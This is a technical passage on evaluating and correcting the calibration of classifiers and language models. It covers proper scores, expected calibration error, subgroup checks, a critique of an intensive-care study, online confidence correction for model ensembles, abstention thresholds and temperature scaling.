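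Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that classifiers should be judged by proper scores instead of calibration measures. Given the costs of a false alarm and a missed case, one can choose the action with the lowest expected cost according to the classifier's probabilities. The actual cost of that action is a proper score for those particular costs. Log loss and the Brier score average such scores over many cost ratios, with the Brier score giving less weight to extreme ones. A lower proper score therefore means that the probabilities lead to better decisions overall.

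Ferrer and Ramos make the scores easier to interpret by dividing them by the score of a classifier that always predicts the base rate. A well-calibrated classifier never scores above 1 on this scale. A value above 1 means that ignoring the evidence would be better than using the classifier's probabilities as they stand.

They keep a calibration measure only as a tool for developers. Their calibration loss is the proper score before recalibration minus the score after it, preferably with a recalibration map fitted to held-out data. Using the Brier score, the classifier that reports 99% and 70% has a calibration loss of 0.0674 − 0.0644 = 0.0030, or 4.4% of its original score. The classifier that reports 99% for everyone has a loss of 0.0081, or 8.3%. These figures are the benefit of adding a recalibration step.

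Ferrer and Ramos have several objections to ECE:

- It needs a companion such as accuracy, and the two may favour different classifiers without offering any way to choose.
- No proper score contains the absolute gap as its calibration part, so ECE does not combine with a refinement term into a measure of overall quality.
- The usual calculation estimates the true frequencies from the same cases on which it measures the gaps, so noise inflates the result.
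- With three or more classes, the usual version checks only the chosen class.

The noise objection has been somewhat weaker since 2024, because V-ECE measures the error on cases that were not used to fit its calibration map. Classwise ECE partly addresses the last objection. The other two still hold and are good reasons not to choose between classifiers by ECE. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* likewise recommends proper scoring rules over other scores for evaluating uncertainty.

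Reporting calibration can be useful even when nobody can change the classifier, although Ferrer and Ramos say it then has no practical role. A doctor who cannot alter the software can still learn that its "96%" means about 86%, and act accordingly. ECE expresses that kind of discrepancy in percentage points, whereas a calibration loss of 0.003 means little to someone who is not comparing scores.

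Proper scores on their own are also a poor measure of calibration. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) points out that a complex model can achieve a low score through high accuracy instead of good calibration. In the 1,000-case example, calibration accounts for less than 4% of the Brier score, so a small gain in accuracy could hide a large loss of calibration.

Different proper scores can also rank classifiers differently. Chidambaram and Ge tested histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its band. Its Brier score was 0.272, slightly better than the 0.275 for the constant confidence, but its log loss was infinite because it gave some correct classes a probability of zero. Lane warns that log loss is unstable when the data contain outliers or wrong labels.

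The Brier score's stability on small test sets helps most when measuring the effect of recalibration. Recalibrating with a one-to-one map, which never merges two different confidences, leaves refinement unchanged, so the change in Brier score is exactly the change in its calibration part. This change can be measured without grouping predictions into bands. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) compared this approach with common calibration-error estimates. Those estimates could substantially overstate or understate the improvement, and they did worse on smaller test sets. Only the square root of the Brier score gave a stable estimate at every size.

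It makes sense to choose between classifiers by a proper score, use calibration loss to decide whether recalibration is worthwhile, and report ECE so that readers know how far to trust the stated percentages.

### Groups whose errors cancel

Suppose a combined classifier gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 cases. It is correct on 90% of the 500 cases that have every source and on 70% of the 500 that lack one. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so the pooled ECE is 0, even though the ECE within each group is 0.10.

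| Cases | Number | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every source present | 500 | 80% | 90% | 0.10 |
| One source missing | 500 | 80% | 70% | 0.10 |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The balance depends on the mix of patients. If the classifier moves to a clinic where 80% of patients lack a source, its accuracy falls to 74% while its confidence stays at 80%, and the pooled ECE rises to 0.06 even though nothing has changed within either group.

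Splitting the Brier score into calibration and refinement does not reveal the problem either, because the calibration part is 0 and the whole score of 0.16 counts as refinement. Reporting 90% for complete cases and 70% for incomplete ones would lower the score to 0.15, but an analyst sees this only after separating the two groups.

To check for such errors, an analyst first records which sources were present for each test case. Three sources give seven patterns with at least one source present, and five give 31, so some patterns will be rare. For those, the signed gap (accuracy minus mean confidence) is more useful than ECE, because noise does not push it upwards. At 80% confidence, the signed gap of a calibrated group of 100 cases has a standard error of 0.04, so a gap of 0.10 is worth investigating. With 25 cases the standard error is 0.08, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.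 An analyst who tests 31 patterns at the 5% level should expect one or two false alarms.

Testing a classifier on complete records with one source deleted is a poor substitute for testing it on cases that really lack that source. Patients without an X-ray may be less ill than the others, or too ill to move. Deleting X-rays from complete records shows how the classifier performs with less evidence, but it doesn't reproduce those differences between patients.

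It also helps to compare cases where the sources agree with cases where they conflict. If a classifier averages two sources, a combined probability of 60% can come from two reports of 60%, or from one of 95% and one of 25%. The right probability may differ between these cases even though the average is the same. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) compare this to the difference between doctors who are all unsure of a diagnosis and doctors who confidently contradict each other. They studied ensembles, in which several models classify the same input. An ensemble can be calibrated on average but overconfident on inputs unlike its training data and underconfident on familiar ones.

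A single correction to the averaged probabilities cannot fix both errors. Heiss and colleagues therefore adjusted the models' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them separately, which reduced log loss by up to 15% on text-classification tasks compared with existing methods. The result suggests that averaging loses information contained in the disagreement, but it may not carry over to sources of different kinds, because their models all read the same text. A combined classifier can be checked by splitting each confidence band into cases where all sources favour the same class and cases where they don't, then comparing the signed gaps.

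Other groups depend on the application, such as age, hospital, language or type of scanner. Checking one characteristic at a time can still miss errors. Suppose a classifier gives 80% confidence to four equally large groups of patients:

| Accuracy | With X-ray | Without X-ray | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| 65 or under | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Both | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The classifier looks perfectly calibrated when cases are grouped by age alone or by whether there is an X-ray alone. But its predicted probabilities are off by 10 percentage points in each of the four combinations of age group and X-ray availability.

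Multicalibration is the requirement that a classifier be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, including groups that overlap:

P(correct | confidence = c, case belongs to group g) = c, for every confidence c and every group g on the list.

In practice the condition allows small errors and ignores combinations of group and confidence that are too rare to test. It covers only the groups on the list, so in the example above the list would have to include the four combinations of age and X-ray. A longer list gives more protection but requires more data. If every patient were a separate group, meeting the condition would require knowing every outcome in advance.

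Multicalibration does not guarantee that confidence is informative within a group. If the groups don't overlap, a classifier can satisfy multicalibration by giving every case its group's accuracy as the confidence. Every case in a group then has the same confidence, so a proper score is still necessary.

### A test case from intensive care

Checking calibration within groups can also produce false alarms if the groups depend on the outcome. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner tested classifiers that estimate the probability of 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. One used health records, one used chest X-rays, and a third, MedFuse, combined features from both. They trained each classifier five times and averaged the results. They also trained a version of MedFuse that gave extra weight to patients with the rarer conditions.

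The table shows averages over the 25 conditions, with calibration errors in percent. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher probability of having it than a randomly chosen patient without it.

| Classifier | AUROC | ECE, all patients | ECE, patients with the condition | ECE, patients without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 0.681 | 1.42 | 60.35 | 14.27 |
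| X-rays | 0.654 | 9.41 | 54.67 | 5.74 |
| Records and X-rays (MedFuse) | 0.739 | 2.08 | 49.20 | 8.86 |
| MedFuse with extra weight on rare conditions | 0.742 | 4.88 | 8.36 | 6.45 |

Lechuga López and colleagues report an ECE of 2% for all patients and 49% for patients with the condition. They conclude that the low overall figure hides severe miscalibration, with systematic overconfidence in positive predictions. The 49% does not support this conclusion, because a perfectly calibrated classifier can have a similar ECE among patients with the condition.

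Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a classifier gives every patient a 10% probability of having it. The classifier is perfectly calibrated across all patients, but its prediction is 90 percentage points too low for those who have the condition and 10 points too high for those who don't.

Better information reduces these gaps but does not remove them. Suppose another calibrated classifier gives a probability of 55% to 100 patients, of whom 55 have the condition, and 5% to 900 patients, of whom 45 have it. Among the 100 patients with the condition, the gap between 100% and the predicted probability is 45 points for 55 patients and 95 points for the other 45, an average of 67.5 points. For any calibrated classifier, this average equals the refinement part of the Brier score divided by the condition's prevalence, here 0.0675/0.10. It therefore reflects how rare the condition is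 and how poorly the classifier separates patients, not calibration error.

The results for individual conditions fit this explanation. The table compares MedFuse with a classifier that predicts the same probability for every patient, equal to the condition's prevalence in the training data. All figures except AUROC are in percent.

| Condition | Prevalence | AUROC | ECE, all patients | ECE, patients with the condition | Same figure if everyone gets the prevalence |
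|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper respiratory disease (other) | 6.3 | 0.649 | 0.68 | 92.1 | 93.7 |
| Gastrointestinal haemorrhage | 7.1 | 0.665 | 1.05 | 89.6 | 92.9 |
| Heart attack | 8.6 | 0.713 | 0.76 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Pleurisy or pneumothorax | 9.9 | 0.663 | 1.43 | 87.9 | 90.1 |
| Acute cerebrovascular disease | 8.0 | 0.856 | 0.88 | 50.6 | 92.0 |
| Conduction disorders of the heart | 10.8 | 0.824 | 2.32 | 41.6 | 89.2 |

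For the first four conditions, MedFuse separates patients only moderately well, and its calibration errors are just below those of the uninformative classifier. The last two conditions are about as rare, but MedFuse recognizes them much better and its calibration errors are far lower. For the first four conditions, equal-count bands give exactly the same errors as equal-width bands, as one would expect if the gaps in all the bands have the same direction.

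If the haemorrhage figures are read as distances from 100% and 0%, the classifier gave patients with a haemorrhage an average probability of 10.4% and the others 7.2%. At the training prevalence of 7.1%, the overall average would be 7.4%, which is close to the actual rate. The classifier mostly failed to distinguish patients who had haemorrhages from those who did not, rather than predicting haemorrhages with too much confidence.

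The confusion probably comes from a mismatch between two formulas. The definition that Lechuga López and colleagues give conditions on the predicted class. It therefore concerns calibration, because it depends on how many of the patients predicted to have pneumonia at a given confidence really have it. Their estimator instead selects patients by their actual label, so it measures the classifier's confidence for patients who have pneumonia.

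The extra weight on rare conditions raises the predicted probability of a condition for patients with and without it. If training counts each patient with a condition nine times, a well-fitted classifier multiplies its odds by nine, so a correct probability of 10% becomes 50%. The fall from 49% to 8% therefore doesn't prove that calibration improved, particularly as AUROC hardly changed and the ECE for all patients more than doubled.

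The low figures for both groups may even come from cancellation. For haemorrhage, the weighted classifier had a calibration error of 12.8% on patients with the condition and 7.7% on the rest. If these were still distances from 100% and 0%, the average probabilities would be 87% and 8%. That would require an AUROC of at least 0.79, but the actual AUROC was 0.656. The calculation probably compares accuracy with confidence in the chosen class, so when many probabilities lie near 50%, right and wrong predictions fall into the same bands and the gaps between confidence and outcome cancel. A positive-class ECE for each condition would show whether the extra weight had made the predicted risks too high.

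Several findings do not depend on the misleading measure. Combining records with X-rays improved AUROC over records alone for 24 of the 25 conditions, but lowered the ECE measured across all patients for only five. Better separation did not bring better calibration, although most of the ECE differences are small enough for noise to matter. Leaving the least certain cases to a doctor also did not help on average. MedFuse's AUROC was 0.705 on the remaining cases, compared with 0.739 on all cases.

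Lechuga López and colleagues found that this failure was worst for conditions with a high ECE among patients who had them. This correlation does not show that miscalibration caused the failure. Conditions that are rare and poorly separated would have a high ECE among these patients anyway, and removing uncertain cases may leave too few patients with the condition for a stable AUROC.

An analyst should test calibration for a rare condition with the positive-class ECE, which groups patients by their predicted probability of the condition. The analyst can then repeat the calculation for patients who have no X-ray, are over 65, or are predicted to have the condition. These groups depend only on information available when the classifier makes its prediction, so a calibrated classifier can pass.

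## Reading calibration by confidence band

A case's confidence band depends only on the classifier's prediction, so a calibrated classifier's accuracy should match its mean confidence within every band. The signed gap (accuracy minus mean confidence) is negative in bands where the classifier is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores these signs, so two classifiers with the same ECE may need opposite corrections.

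### How large a gap has to be

The standard error of a signed gap is about √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy of the band and n its number of cases. For the 1,000-case table used to calculate ECE, this gives:

| Confidence band | Cases | Signed gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 100 | +0.05 | 0.049 | +1.0 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 100 | +0.01 | 0.047 | +0.2 |
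| 0.70–0.79 | 150 | −0.03 | 0.037 | −0.8 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 200 | −0.08 | 0.030 | −2.7 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 450 | −0.10 | 0.016 | −6.1 |

The lowest band looks underconfident, but its gap is only one standard error, which chance could easily produce. The gap in the top band is six standard errors. Someone who acts on every verdict above 0.9 would expect 18 of the 450 verdicts (4%) to be wrong, but 63 are.

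The 0.80s band needs more care, because checking five bands raises the chance of a false alarm. If a calibrated classifier has a 5% chance of a gap beyond two standard errors in each band, it has a 23% chance of at least one such gap across the five. Raising the threshold to about 2.6 standard errors brings that chance back to 5%, and the gap in the 0.80s band is still just above the threshold.

This standard error is calculated from the observed accuracy, so it describes how precisely the test has measured the gap. The noise-floor calculation used the stated confidence, so it described how much a calibrated classifier would vary. In the top band, the stated confidence gives a standard error of 0.009, so the same gap is about 11 standard errors. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) makes the same distinction for reliability diagrams, resampling outcomes from the original forecasts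 to draw "consistency bands" and from recalibrated forecasts to draw "confidence bands". (Here "band" means a strip around a curve.) A later paper with the same main title, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), draws consistency bands by default because they address whether chance alone could explain the gaps.

The formula fails in small bands. If a band has five verdicts and all are right, its standard error is zero, which would imply certainty. *Active Bayesian Assessment for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) gives each band's unknown accuracy a beta distribution and updates that distribution with the observed outcomes. If the starting distribution is uniform, five right verdicts out of five give a 95% interval from 54% to nearly 100%. This method showed overconfidence in image and text classifiers on all five data sets when it used the full test sets, but with 100 cases the intervals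 were too wide to show whether the classifiers were miscalibrated.

Berta and colleagues also split calibration error into overconfident and underconfident parts. In the 1,000-case table, the three negative gaps contribute 0.0655 to ECE and the two positive ones 0.006.

If the bands are all underconfident or all overconfident, ECE equals the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, however the analyst chooses the bands. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports an example from Laya, a small model that reads a text and a list of options and gives each option a probability. Its mean confidence was 0.553 and its accuracy 0.767, and every occupied band was underconfident. ECE was 0.214 with 10, 15 or 20 equal-width bands and with equal-count bands. In a system that passes doubtful cases to a person or a larger model, such underconfidence wastes money on needless referrals,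 whereas overconfidence lets errors through.

### Common shapes and their causes

The pattern of gaps across the bands can suggest how the classifier combined its sources. Suppose it combines two calibrated sources on a two-class problem with a base rate of 50%. If the sources are copies of each other and the classifier adds their log-odds, it counts all the evidence twice, so the correct log-odds are half the stated ones. If the sources are independent and it averages their log-odds, the correct log-odds are twice the stated ones.

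| Stated confidence | Accuracy if evidence counts twice | Signed gap | Accuracy if evidence counts half | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | −0.05 | 69% | +0.09 |
| 75% | 63% | −0.12 | 90% | +0.15 |
| 90% | 75% | −0.15 | 99% | +0.09 |
| 99% | 91% | −0.08 | 100% | +0.01 |

Overconfidence in every confidence band, with the largest gap near 90%, suggests that the combination rule counted shared evidence more than once. Underconfidence that is largest in the middle bands suggests that the rule averaged sources with different information. A source that was miscalibrated before the combination can produce either pattern, so it helps to draw a reliability diagram for each source alone.

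The 1,000-case classifier is clearly overconfident only in its top two bands. Complete double counting is a poor explanation, because accuracy in every band is 1.5 to 2.4 standard errors higher than it would produce. Partial overlap is plausible, because if the correct log-odds were 0.65 times the stated ones, accuracy in the five bands would be 53%, 60%, 67%, 76% and 89%, all within 1.7 standard errors of the observed values.

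A single source that sometimes gives a probability near 1 and is wrong could also be the cause. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst can split the top band into cases where several sources gave fairly high probabilities and cases where one extreme source outweighed the rest. Overlap would produce errors mainly in the first group, while a faulty source would produce them mainly in the second.

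One classifier can be overconfident in some bands and underconfident in others, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* points out. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *UniJev*, trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about text, images and video. Its overall accuracy was 79.2% and its mean confidence 75.3%, which suggests mild underconfidence. About half of its image verdicts had a confidence of 90–95%, and nearly all of those were right. But of the roughly 40 text verdicts with more than 95% confidence, only 70% were right. The standard error for so small a group is about 7 percentage points, but a gap of at least 25 points is still too large for chance to explain.

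The underconfidence on images probably comes from training. Wang and colleagues gave the correct option a target probability of 0.9 instead of 1, a technique called label smoothing, which discourages confidences above 90%. The same model trained with a target of 1 was less underconfident on images, with a gap of +0.015 instead of +0.054. (Wang and colleagues subtract accuracy from confidence, so their signs are the reverse of those used here.)

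A diagram for all cases can also mix overconfidence on some cases with underconfidence on others. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested Laya on 1,065 synthetic questions. On questions with 12 options, it was 72.2% accurate with a mean confidence of 94.7%. On questions with three to five options, it was 68.7% accurate with a mean confidence of 63.3%. Laya was therefore overconfident by about eight standard errors on the first group and underconfident by about three on the second. The ECE for all questions together was 0.073, but the average ECE of the four question types was 0.143. Part of that average is noise, since two of the types had too few questions to show any miscalibration.

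### Gaps that change and cases that move

ECE can change because the gaps inside the bands change or because cases move between bands. Suppose the five gaps in the 1,000-case table stay the same, but the shares of cases change:

| Confidence band | Absolute gap | Old share | New share | Old contribution | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 0.05 | 10% | 30% | 0.0050 | 0.0150 |
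| 0.60–0.69 | 0.01 | 10% | 25% | 0.0010 | 0.0025 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 0.03 | 15% | 20% | 0.0045 | 0.0060 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 0.08 | 20% | 15% | 0.0160 | 0.0120 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 0.10 | 45% | 10% | 0.0450 | 0.0100 |
| ECE | | | | 0.0715 | 0.0455 |

No band is better calibrated, but ECE falls by more than a third because the classifier now makes fewer predictions at high confidence, where it is poorly calibrated. If the accuracy in each band also stays the same, overall accuracy falls from 77.5% to 69.1%, which means 85 more errors per 1,000 cases.

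An analyst can separate the two effects with this identity:

change in ECE = sum of (new share − old share) × old |gap| + sum of new share × (new |gap| − old |gap|).

The first sum (−0.026 here) is the effect of movement, and the second (0 here) is the effect of changed gaps. Noise affects both, so small differences mean little.

*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* gives a smaller example. A classifier gives an event a 30% probability in one type of case and 60% in another, but the event happens half the time in both, so the gaps are 0.2 and 0.1. Its ECE can be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.2, depending on how common each type is. The paper proposes a measure that depends much less on this mix. In a simulation where only the mix changed, the measure stayed constant while ECE varied. This makes it useful for comparing classifiers tested on different cases. Estimating the average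 calibration error in practice still requires ECE, calculated with the mix of cases expected there. A simple compromise is to report the gaps for both classifiers and weight them by the same shares of each type of case.

Adding a source almost always moves cases between bands, because it raises the log-odds of some cases and lowers those of others. In the clinic with two independent tests, adding the second test's log-odds moves every patient out of the 80s band, either up to 94.1% or down to 50%, and the classifier stays perfectly calibrated. If the second test is a copy of the first, every patient moves up but accuracy doesn't improve. The new confidence is justified only if the classifier is also right more often about the patients who move up.

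Even a useful source of evidence can raise ECE. Suppose a new source moves 100 cases in the 1,000-case table from the 0.70s band to the top band, and the accuracy and mean confidence of each band stay the same. Overall accuracy rises from 77.5% to 78.9%, but ECE rises from 0.0715 to 0.0785, because more cases are now in the band with the largest gap between confidence and accuracy.

An analyst can check the effect of a new source of evidence by running the old and new classifiers on the same cases and counting how many moved from each confidence band to each other band. For each large group that moved, the analyst compares its accuracy with its old and new confidence. If 100 cases moved from 75% to 96% confidence and only 74 of the new verdicts are right, the source mostly added confidence.

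Training can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues continued training their model with a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded confident correct answers. The share of image verdicts above 95% confidence rose from 3% to 82%, while accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.2%. The signed gap went from +0.054 to −0.099.

### A change of workload

If a classifier's confidence drops when the questions get harder, its cases move to lower bands and the gaps between confidence and accuracy may stay the same, as in the example where ECE fell to 0.0455. If its confidence stays high, its cases remain in the high bands, where accuracy falls and the gaps widen.

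Language models tend to lower their confidence too little as questions get harder. Michael and colleagues used one set of questions with four levels of difficulty, set by how close an answer must be to the true value. As the permitted error shrank, the models' accuracy fell faster than their confidence, so they became more overconfident.

A calibration result is therefore specific to both the classifier and the workload. Laya was underconfident by 0.21 in the test described earlier. Its English version was overconfident by 0.11 on the 764 text questions used by Wang and colleagues, and by 0.03 on Khan and Misri's multiple-choice and rating questions. The three tests may not have used the same release and settings, but a builder who read only one of them could easily have corrected the confidence in the wrong direction.

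### MARGIN

*MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a way to keep correcting confidence as the workload changes. Several language models answer the same question, and each gives a confidence with its answer. A coordinating program adds up the confidences for each distinct answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. It later determines which answers were right, for example by running the code the models wrote.

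MARGIN divides the confidence scale into three equal bands and keeps two running averages for every model in every band, one of its accuracy and one of its stated confidence. After each result, the new average is 96% of the old one plus 4% of the latest value, so the last 25 or so results in a band matter most. The correction factor is

factor = average accuracy/average stated confidence.

If a model has been right 60% of the time at an average confidence of 90%, the correction factor is 0.67, and the next time it states 90% confidence, the corrected value is 60%. MARGIN caps corrected values at 100%. Average accuracy and average confidence both start at the middle of the band, so the initial factor is 1 and the stated confidence doesn't change.

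A band with few results gives an unreliable factor, so MARGIN shrinks it towards the model's overall factor, which covers all its bands. With n results in the band, the band's factor has a weight of n/(n + 100) and the overall factor has the rest. For example, with 25 results, a band factor of 0.67 and an overall factor of 0.90 combine to 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.85.

Armstrong proves that the estimate is biased, even when the model's accuracy is constant, if failures change the average faster than successes do. For a model that is right 80% of the time, an average that moves twice as fast after a failure settles at 67%.

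The full pool had 18 open-weight models, several of them from 2024 or earlier. Armstrong tested workload changes on the nine that ran on cloud services. Each correction method first learned from one set of questions and then continued on another. The table shows ECE on the new questions in percentage points. Online Platt scaling was the best of five simpler methods in all six tests. It fits a logistic curve to each model's confidence and adjusts the curve slightly after every result.

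| Old and new questions | Stated confidence | MARGIN | Online Platt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval to BigCodeBench (coding) | 66.8 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| MBPP to BigCodeBench (coding) | 66.8 | 11.9 | 13.4 |
| MMLU science to MMLU-Pro business | 18.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K to MATH (mathematics) | 26.2 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| HumanEval, then the same tasks with stricter tests | 8.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| MBPP, then the same tasks with stricter tests | 18.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

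The models' confidence was very inaccurate on the hard BigCodeBench tasks, and MARGIN removed about four-fifths of the calibration error. Online Platt scaling removed nearly as much, so most of the gain comes from learning from results at all. MARGIN's lead over online Platt scaling is clear in the two tests that move to BigCodeBench, barely distinguishable from chance in mathematics, and inconclusive in the other three tests. Its much larger lead over three of the other methods depends partly on their settings. Those methods use each model's last 200 results, so after about 130 usable BigCodeBench results, they were still using some results from older, easier tasks. The ECE figures pool all nine models, so one model's overconfidence can cancel another's underconfidence.

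Among the 18 models tested on BigCodeBench, those that stated higher confidence tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.69 between mean confidence and accuracy. When one model was right and another wrong on the same task, the more confident one was right only 42.4% of the time, counting ties as half. Applying the same increasing correction to every model could not fix this, because it would leave the order of their confidences unchanged. MARGIN, which corrects each model separately, raised the figure to 63.4%.

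The better ranking also raised the share of BigCodeBench tasks on which the vote chose a correct answer, from 13.9% to 27.9%. The uncorrected vote was often tied, but breaking ties at random raised its score only to 15.1%. Armstrong did not compare the vote with using the best single model. The winning answer's vote total is not a probability, so a builder who needs a confidence for the combined verdict still has to calibrate it separately.

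Dividing confidence into bands helped little on BigCodeBench. With the results processed in a slightly different order, ECE after HumanEval was 13.1 points with three bands and 13.0 with one, but 16.2 with ten and 20.0 with twenty. The raw error of 66.8 points is possible only if the models' confidences were mostly high, so most results probably fell into the top band, and finer bands split them into groups too small to learn from quickly. On the stricter MBPP tests, three bands beat one by about half a point. Removing shrinkage improved the results in two of the six tests and made no clear difference in the other four.

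MARGIN did worse when it started on BigCodeBench with no history. Its ECE was 13.0 points across all 18 models, and four of the five simpler methods beat it by 3.8 to 9.0 points. Armstrong does not isolate the cause, but slow learning could explain it. With about 136 results per model, the initial assumption that stated confidence is correct keeps an average weight of about 18%. The raw error was 72.7 points, and 18% of that is about 13 points, which matches MARGIN's ECE.

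Faster learning also helped after the move from HumanEval. Giving each new result a weight of 8% instead of 4% reduced ECE from 13.1 to 10.4 points, while a weight of 0.5% left it at 47.1. But the 8% weight made ECE worse on both sets of stricter tests, where the workload changed less. A builder therefore needs some idea of how abruptly the workload changes to choose a sensible learning speed.

The more serious limitation is that these tests gave MARGIN feedback on whether every model's answer was right. When Armstrong updated only the model with the highest corrected confidence on each task, ECE after the two moves to BigCodeBench rose by 33.5 and 29.9 points, to 46.5 and 41.8. Models that the program rarely selected kept corrections learned on the easier tasks. The five simpler methods had even higher errors under this restriction. Checking some unselected answers would be an obvious remedy,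 but Armstrong did not test it.

### Setting a threshold for abstention

Many systems act on confident verdicts and abstain on the rest, leaving them to a person. A band table gives a better threshold than the stated confidence does:

1. Compute the accuracy of each band, with its standard error, on held-out cases like those expected in use.
2. Decide how costly a wrong verdict is compared with abstaining. If it costs five times as much, acting pays when accuracy exceeds 1 − 1/5, or 80%.
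3. Act only in the bands whose accuracy clearly exceeds that level.
4. Check the resulting error rate on fresh cases, because the chosen bands may have looked good by luck.

In the 1,000-case table, the top band qualifies, with an accuracy of 86% and a standard error of 1.6 points. The 0.80s band would qualify if judged by its stated confidence of 85%, but its accuracy is only 77%.

Some organizations instead set a limit on the average error rate of all the verdicts they act on. The analyst then adds up cases and errors from the top band downwards:

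| Lowest confidence acted on | Share of cases answered | Error rate implied by confidence | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45% | 4.0% | 14.0% |
| 0.80 | 65% | 7.4% | 16.8% |
| 0.70 | 80% | 10.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.60 | 90% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 16.6% | 22.5% |

An analyst who wants at most 10% errors and trusts the stated confidence would choose a threshold of 0.80 and get 16.8% errors. None of these thresholds meets the target. The analyst could look for a more accurate group within the top band, but if there is none, they have to accept fewer answers or improve the classifier.

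If the gaps differ between known types of case, each type needs its own threshold. Khan and Misri aimed for a 10% error rate with Laya. Using a single threshold allowed answers to only 6.9% of the questions, and 13.0% of those answers were wrong, because many of the highest confidence scores belonged to overconfident 12-option questions. Using a separate threshold for each type raised the share answered to 45.4%, with 10.3% errors, without changing any confidence scores. Recalibrating each type and then using one threshold did about as well, with 46.3% answered and 10.5% errors. A language model wrote and labelled all these questions, so the exact figures may not hold for real questions.

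*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tests a system that abstains without a fitted threshold. An agent running on GPT-5.4 searches the web and scholarly papers, runs code where useful, and then labels each claim confirmed, refuted or uncertain. It labeled six of 95 claims uncertain and was right on 97.8% of the other 89.

The percentages correspond to 87 right answers and two wrong ones, with six of the 95 claims left for a person to check. A simpler system with the same model and web search answered all 95 claims and also got two wrong, so abstaining didn't reduce the number of errors. With only two errors in 89 answers, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 7.8%, so the test can't show which system is safer.

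The agent's ECE of 0.051 also looks much worse than the simpler system's 0.010, but Yang counted each "uncertain" answer as wrong and kept its stated confidence. If the six "uncertain" answers had an average confidence of 50% and fell into bands of their own, they would account for 0.032 of the 0.051. When a system can abstain, its ECE is easier to interpret if it covers only the answered cases and is reported with the share answered.

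Fitting a threshold for this agent would take many more claims. To show with 95% confidence that a band's error rate is below 5%, an analyst needs at least 59 verdicts in that band if none are wrong, and more if any are. Yang's whole test set is barely large enough for one such band.

A fitted threshold should still work on new cases of the same kind. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, recalibrated an image model on half of a set of photographs and found an ECE of 0.027 on that half and 0.030 on the other. They also used bands of a small model's confidence to decide when to call a larger one. On a scale where random choice scores 0.5 and higher is better, this method scored 0.80 on ordinary photographs but only 0.54 on photographs with heavy artificial fog.

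A builder therefore needs to keep checking the accuracy of each band after deployment. Abstention makes this harder, because people review the uncertain cases and may never look at the confident ones. The builder then can't measure accuracy in the top band, where an undetected gap between confidence and accuracy does the most harm. Also reviewing a small random sample of the confident verdicts makes that measurement possible.

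## Correcting confidence without retraining

Recalibration can often close the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy without changing the trained classifier. It uses labelled held-out cases to fit a map from the original confidence scores to more accurate ones. This takes much less computation than the main alternative, retraining the classifier with a calibration penalty.

As when measuring calibration, the held-out cases used to fit the calibration map must not have been used to train the sources or fit their weights. *Probability calibration*, a guide to the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that a map fitted to training cases gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

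### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the raw scores of all classes by one number T, the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

p = softmax(z/T),

where z is the list of raw scores. If only the probabilities are available, raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the same result. With two classes, the new log-odds are the old log-odds divided by T. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. The analyst chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out cases. Dividing every score by the same number leaves the highest score the highest, so the chosen class never changes.

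In the 1,000-case table used to calculate expected calibration error (ECE), the top band has a mean confidence of 0.96 but an accuracy of 0.86. Its mean confidence corresponds to log-odds of 3.18. Dividing by a temperature of 1.75 gives 1.82, or a probability of 0.86. The table below applies the same temperature to every band, treating each case as having its band's mean confidence and keeping it in its original band. The last two columns show Platt scaling, described below.

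| Original band | Accuracy | Original confidence | Confidence with T = 1.75 | Signed gap | Confidence after Platt scaling | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.529 | +0.071 | 0.617 | −0.017 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.588 | +0.072 | 0.661 | −0.001 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.652 | +0.068 | 0.708 | +0.012 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.729 | +0.041 | 0.764 | +0.006 |
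| 0.90–1.00 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.860 | 0.000 | 0.862 | −0.002 |
| ECE | | 0.0715 | 0.033 | | 0.006 | |

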